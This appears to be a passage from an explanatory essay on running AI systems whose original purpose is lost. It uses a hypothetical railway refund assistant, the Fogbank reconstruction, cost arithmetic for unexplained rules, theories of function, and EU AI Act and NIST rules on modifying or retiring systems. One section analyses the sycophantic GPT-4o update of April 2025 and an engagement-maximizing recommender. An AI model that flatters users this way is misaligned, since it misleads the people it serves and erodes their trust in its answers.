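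According to Historic Mysteries, a popular history website, the new factory cleaned its ingredients with processes that had not existed when Fogbank was first made. The cleaning removed a substance that produced an impurity Fogbank needed. The original makers had not known that the impurity mattered. Once the new team understood this, it could control the material's quality better than the original makers had. In answers reproduced by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, NNSA calls the new Fogbank "as good as, if not better than, the original product". The ingredients are secret, so outsiders can't check the chemistry.

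If this account is right, NNSA could have interviewed every original chemist, gotten complete and honest answers, and still made bad Fogbank. Better records of the process would have helped only if they happened to include the purity of the ingredients.

The same thing could happen to a trained system. Suppose the refund assistant learned from conversations at one office, where staff habitually mentioned unclaimed refunds before saying goodbye. The designers never noticed the habit and believed that their instructions had made the assistant helpful, so the railway could not have learned about it from interviews or design documents. Years later, the railway retrains the assistant on conversations cleaned up by removing everything after the customer's main question, and the assistant stops mentioning refunds.

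A team can reduce the risk by first reproducing the old system with its old data, then making one change at a time and comparing the results. NNSA's pilot plant served a similar purpose. According to GAO, work there showed that certain techniques significantly affected the quality of the material, but NNSA did less of this work than planned.

Fogbank was easier to reconstruct than many AI systems in one respect. Everyone knew what the material was for, and NNSA could tell when a batch was unusable. The railway has no comparable way to check its guess about the reason for a $40 limit.

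### Writing up a reconstruction

Pittaras and McGregor's method is a good starting point for the write-up. Their annotators link each label to the passages that support it, mark it as "known" or "potential", and add a comment explaining their reasoning. For a reconstructed purpose, the team should also list the rival explanations that the evidence has not ruled out. The railway's entries might look like this:

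| Claim | Confidence | Main evidence | Surviving rivals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The assistant exists to handle refund claims | Known | The contract with the firm | None |
| The limit kept the claims team's workload manageable | Potential, about 70% | The increase from $25 to $40 after the storm | The payment company raised its own limit that week |
| The limit was not mainly a defence against fraud | Potential, about 90% | The test that pays three claims on one day | The designers overlooked repeated claims |
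| The designers had a reason for choosing $40 instead of $50 | Unknown | None | Somebody picked a round number |

The percentages are judgements, so a second person should make their own estimates before seeing the first person's. Large differences are worth keeping in the file. Pittaras and McGregor treat disagreement between annotators as a sign that a case is obscure, and averaging the estimates would hide that disagreement. For each uncertain claim, the team should note what evidence would settle it, such as the payment company's old contract.

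The write-up should also include evidence against its conclusion, such as the handbook page about fraud, with its date and the reason for giving it less weight. It should quote important passages exactly, because a paraphrase can turn somebody's guess into a statement of fact. The team should put its members' names and the date at the top and label the document a reconstruction. Otherwise, the next person to inherit the assistant may mistake it for something the designers wrote.

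## Deciding what to do when the purpose stays unknown or disputed

After reconstructing the purpose of its $40 limit, the railway is about 70% confident that the limit kept the claims team's workload manageable, but it has no idea why the figure was $40. It still has to decide whether to raise the limit. An operator in this position can keep the system unchanged, restrict it to what somebody has tested, write a new purpose and validate the system against it, or retire the system. The same options apply to a single rule.

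### What speaks for each option

An unexplained rule may be preventing a problem that people have forgotten because the rule works. G. K. Chesterton made this case for caution in *The Thing* (1929), where a reformer who sees no use for a gate across a road must find out what it was for before removing it. His advice doesn't help when nobody can find out the purpose. Leaving a system unchanged doesn't keep it equally safe either, because fares, fraud and passengers' habits change.

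An organisation can limit a system without knowing what it was meant to do. The railway, for example, could let the assistant pay only the kinds of claim that its surviving tests cover, and send the rest to staff. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), part of a voluntary risk framework from the US standards institute, similarly recommends that organisations set a system's scope according to its capability and context. But the test with three $35 claims shows only that the assistant pays them all, not that the railway should want it to.

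A purpose that people remember can also be obsolete, as with the 1960s requirements for the B61 bomb. The railway can then state what it wants now and validate the assistant against that, which replaces a historical question with one its managers can answer. This usually takes the most work, because the old tests may check the wrong things and a new document doesn't change the habits the model learned in training.

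Retiring a system makes sense when nobody can name a present benefit that justifies the risk, or when testing cannot establish a limit on a serious harm. NIST asks organisations to consider workable alternatives that don't use AI. For the railway, the alternative might be the tedious paper form that so many passengers gave up on, so retiring the assistant would also cost people money.

### Pricing an unexplained rule

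Suppose the railway has also inherited the rule "Send every claim on a foreign ticket to the claims team." Following the rule costs $2,000 a month in extra staff time. Removing it creates a 5% chance each month of losing $100,000, perhaps because an old contract with a foreign ticket seller penalizes wrong payments. A lawyer could read the contracts and settle the question for $1,500.

| Choice | Expected cost in the first month |
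| --- | --- |
| Keep the rule | $2,000 |
| Remove it | 5% × $100,000 = $5,000 |
| Investigate, then keep or remove it | $1,500 + 5% × $2,000 = $1,600 |

Investigating is cheapest because in 95% of cases it lets the railway drop the rule safely. In the other 5%, the lawyer finds the penalty clause and the railway keeps paying $2,000.

In this arithmetic, 5% is the chance that the railway still needs the rule, and removing a needed rule leads to the loss within a month. The 5% could instead combine a 50% chance that the clause exists with a 10% chance each month that, if it exists, it causes the loss. Removal would still cost $5,000 on average in the first month. But half the time the lawyer would tell the railway to keep the rule, so investigating would cost $1,500 + 50% × $2,000 = $2,500, more than keeping the rule without investigating. The investigation would pay for itself in the second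 month, when its total cost would reach $3,500, compared with $4,000 for keeping the rule.

One month's costs are a poor basis for deciding on a rule that may last for years. In the original example, keeping the rule for a year costs $24,000, while investigating first costs an average of $1,500 + 5% × $24,000 = $2,700. Removing the rule without investigating costs an average of about $6,100, provided that the railway restores it after the first loss. The railway also needs to know whether its 5% is the chance that the clause exists or the share of months in which a known mishap occurs. If everyone knew that the clause existed and that a mishap would trigger it in 5% of months, leaving the rule out for a year would cost an average of $60,000, and the lawyer would have nothing to discover.

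Real investigations make mistakes. Let *q* be the chance that the lawyer overlooks a clause that exists, and *r* the chance that she reports one that doesn't apply. An overlooked clause costs $100,000 instead of $2,000, and a false report costs $2,000 instead of nothing. The expected cost in the first month is then

$1,600 + $4,900*q* + $1,900*r*

If both error rates are 10%, this comes to $2,280, so keeping the rule is cheaper for that month. The two choices cost the same when both rates are about 6%. Over a year, investigating with 10% error rates costs about $5,470, far less than the $24,000 cost of keeping the rule but only slightly less than removing the rule without investigating.

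These yearly figures assume that the railway can recover from a loss. Suppose instead that the rule stops the assistant from exposing foreign passengers' passport numbers, which nobody can make secret again after a leak. If the railway values that harm at $1 million, removing the rule without investigating has an expected cost of $50,000, which is more than keeping the rule costs over two years. Even with no false reports, investigating beats keeping the rule in the first month only if the chance of overlooking the danger is below 0.8%.

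If the harm could close the company or kill somebody, a limit on the probability makes more sense than an average. Suppose the railway will remove the rule only if the chance that the rule is still needed is below 1 in 1,000. An investigation with 10% error rates that finds no need for the rule lowers that chance from 5% to about 0.6%, and a second, independent one with the same result lowers it to about 0.07%. Two investigators who read the same incomplete archive are not independent, so the second result may add little. Keeping the rule in the meantime leaves the railway free to remove it later.

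### Should the designers' purpose bind?

In these calculations, a rule's history matters only as evidence about present losses. Philosophers who study artefacts disagree about whether that history also matters in its own right.

One view is that an artefact's function is what its makers intended. The best argument for this view is that it accounts for things that fail or are new. A smoke detector that never worked is still a smoke detector, and the makers' intention explains why people can call it broken. A prototype has a function before anyone has used it. In *Technical Functions* (2010), Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas develop a careful version of this view. They argue that designers devise a "use plan", a series of actions for reaching a goal with the object, and communicate it to users. The designers also need good grounds for believing that the object can do its part, so declaring a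 pebble a headache cure doesn't make it one.

A rival view bases function on use and selection. Ruth Millikan, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), explains a thing's function by what its predecessors did that led to more of them being made, although she also allows functions that derive from makers' intentions. Beth Preston's *Why Is a Wing Like a Spoon?* (1998) applies the historical account to artefacts and adds a second kind of function, the role a thing currently plays in a system. Aspirin shows the appeal of this approach. Its makers first sold it for pain and fever, but companies now produce low-dose tablets because aspirin helps prevent blood clots. To explain those tablets, one has to look at what doctors and patients found the drug useful for.

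Stafford Beer, a British researcher in cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and organisations), held that the purpose of a system is what it does. In *What Is Cybernetics?*, a lecture published in 2002, he argued that observed fact is a better starting point than assumed good intentions, and that it is pointless to claim a system's purpose is something it constantly fails to do. An operator with no records of the intended purpose can use this approach because the system's behaviour can still be observed. It also stops an organisation from excusing persistent harm by pointing to its mission statement.

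Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour fits any goal doesn't refute Beer, because he was not trying to infer a hidden goal. His dictum does make it harder to call anything a malfunction. The word "constantly" helps by separating a steady result from an occasional lapse, but on his view a smoke detector that has never worked would still have no purpose connected with smoke.

Korinek and Balwit come close to Beer's view when they define a goal as a summary description of what an entity is attempting to achieve, and treat goals and actions as largely interchangeable descriptions. Yet they tell two versions of a story about a social network's recommendation system. In one, the developer learns of its harmful effects and carries on, and in the other he is dismayed. The system maximizes engagement in both, so an observer could not tell from its output whether the developer got what he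 wanted or had set the wrong goal.

Another argument against binding successors is that it would deprive them of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People must also be able to reset their goals, and can lose control by becoming unable to do so. By this standard, a railway that could never depart from its supplier's original purpose would not control its assistant, however well the assistant worked. But the paper also counts it as a failure when people replace productive goals with unproductive ones, and it treats control as always relative to a particular person or group. A railway that turned the assistant into a tool for discouraging claims would gain control in a way that harmed its passengers.

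### Words and purposes in law

Judges face a similar choice when they apply a statute whose authors are dead or never agreed on a single aim. In 1892, the US Supreme Court considered a law against bringing foreigners into the country under contract to perform "labor or service of any kind". A New York church had hired an English pastor. The Court accepted that the words covered him, but ruled for the church because Congress had meant to stop imports of cheap manual labour.

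Henry Hart and Albert Sacks gave the classic defence of this approach in *The Legal Process*, teaching materials from 1958. They argued that a judge should normally assume that the legislature consisted of reasonable people pursuing reasonable purposes, and read its words to serve those purposes. Legislators can't foresee every case, and a reading that defeats a law's purpose doesn't serve them.

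Antonin Scalia, a later Supreme Court justice, used the church case as an example of what judges should not do. In *A Matter of Interpretation* (1997), he argued that people are bound by the law a legislature enacts, not by what its members had in mind, because citizens have only the text to read. A judge who looks for the legislature's purpose may also find his own instead, especially if he describes that purpose broadly.

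European lawyers normally combine the methods. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the code's rules on who at an AI company is responsible for systemic risks. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, then the surrounding text and related law, then the purpose. It also applies proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a reading should give a rule practical effect.

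When a purpose is lost, Scalia's worry becomes more serious. Hart and Sacks would let the railway attribute a reasonable aim to the rule about foreign tickets, but such an aim is easy to invent, as it is for a language model asked to explain a line it has never seen. The rule's wording survives, so following it until the investigation ends is a sensible default when a mistake could do serious harm. This is less sensible when the rule itself causes the harm, as when the line about strikes keeps passengers from the claim form.

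### Five verdicts on one update

These positions lead to different conclusions about the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI released although it had instructed the assistant in its Model Spec not to flatter people "all the time".

| Position | What the update was for | Verdict on the flattery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Makers' intention | Helping users | A malfunction |
| Use and selection | Partly pleasing users, because their approval in tests helped to get it released | To that extent, it worked |
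| Beer's dictum | Whatever it constantly did, including flattery | Part of its purpose, whatever OpenAI had written |
| The words of the Model Spec | Helping users, without flattering them "all the time" | Arguably allowed in moderation |
| The purpose of the Model Spec | Giving people honest help | A violation, even in moderation |

The selection account is weaker for this update than for aspirin, because the update had no long history of use and OpenAI soon selected against it. Beer's verdict depends on what counts as part of the system. The model alone flattered people, but the model and the company monitoring it together corrected the fault within days.

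The makers' intention and the purpose of the Model Spec both support withdrawing the update. The selection account could support offering the update only to people who choose a flattering companion. Beer's dictum supports describing the purpose honestly and then asking whether anybody wants it. The answer may lead to a new purpose or to retirement.

None of the three theories of function settles what to do, because identifying a system's function doesn't oblige anyone to preserve it. Even if pleasing users was one of the update's functions, OpenAI had no obligation to keep it. A successor has the strongest reason to follow the designers' purpose when other people have relied on it, such as users who were told what the system was for or a regulator who approved it for a certain use.

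### Who may decide under EU law

The EU's AI Act protects this kind of reliance. *Article 3*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, defines "intended purpose" as the use that the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as specified in the provider's instructions, promotional and sales materials and statements, and technical documentation. A claim in a brochure therefore counts even if the designer privately hoped for something else. The amendments of July 2026 left this definition unchanged.

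Elsewhere, the Act's rules also depend on what a system does. Under the amended text, an AI component counts as a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger them. The European Union also added a ban, effective from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers providers who intend this use, and also those whose systems make it a foreseeable and reproducible result and lack reasonable safeguards, so a provider cannot avoid the ban simply by claiming a different purpose. For organisations that use such a system, the ban depends only on their own purpose.

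An operator may give a system a new purpose, but may take on the provider's duties by doing so. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, this happens in three cases:

- The operator puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, although a contract can allocate the duties differently.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
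- It changes the intended purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

If the railway adapted its refund assistant to rank job applicants, the third case would probably apply, because recruitment is one of the Act's high-risk areas. If the railway only raised the $40 limit, the assistant would presumably still not be high-risk, and Article 25 would leave the choice to the railway, subject to its contracts.

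The second case matters for anyone who wants to delete an unexplained rule. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the original conformity assessment (the check against the Act's requirements) and it either affects compliance or changes the purpose that the provider assessed. Suppose a recruitment system has a rule that sends borderline applicants to a person. An employer who deletes the rule could weaken the human oversight that the Act requires, and so become the system's provider. Without the original assessment, the employer may be unable to tell whether the provider had planned for the change. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels research centre CERRE, noted in June that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

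When another company takes over as provider, the original provider loses that status for that system. The original provider must give its successor targeted technical access, including for testing, as well as the documents and information about known failure modes described earlier. The July amendments also introduced fines for breaching these duties.

Article 25 takes effect on the same postponed dates as the other high-risk rules. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan on another extension, because the dates no longer depend on when technical standards are ready. Until those dates, and afterwards for many older systems, the law discourages changes. Older high-risk systems are exempt if their design is unchanged, and the exemption also covers new units of the same type and model. An operator may therefore have a legal reason to keep a rule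 that nobody can explain.

### Who may retire a system

Under Article 20 of the AI Act, a provider with reason to believe that its high-risk system breaks the Act must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The Act's definition of a recall includes returning the system to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling it. A provider that can no longer produce the required documentation of a system's purpose may have a breach to correct, but forgetting the purpose is not a separate ground for retiring the system.

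NIST gives more advice on retiring systems in its voluntary framework. It recommends that organisations have procedures for decommissioning systems without increasing risk, and that they include decommissioning in their plans for monitoring systems after release. Executive leadership should take responsibility for decisions about risk, and specific people should know they are responsible for replacing, disengaging or deactivating a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use.

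That test can't be used when nobody knows the intended use. Under another part of the framework, organisations are meant to re-evaluate the business value of existing systems, and an operator with no record of a system's intended use should do this first. If managers can agree on a present use, they can judge the system by it; otherwise they have a good reason to retire it. NIST is revising the framework and plans to update its playbook of suggested actions afterwards, so these provisions may change.

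To retire the assistant safely, the railway would need to settle the claims already in the queue and give passengers another way to apply before the assistant goes offline. The railway should also keep a copy of the assistant with its prompts and logs, because a passenger may later dispute a refusal that nobody there can explain.
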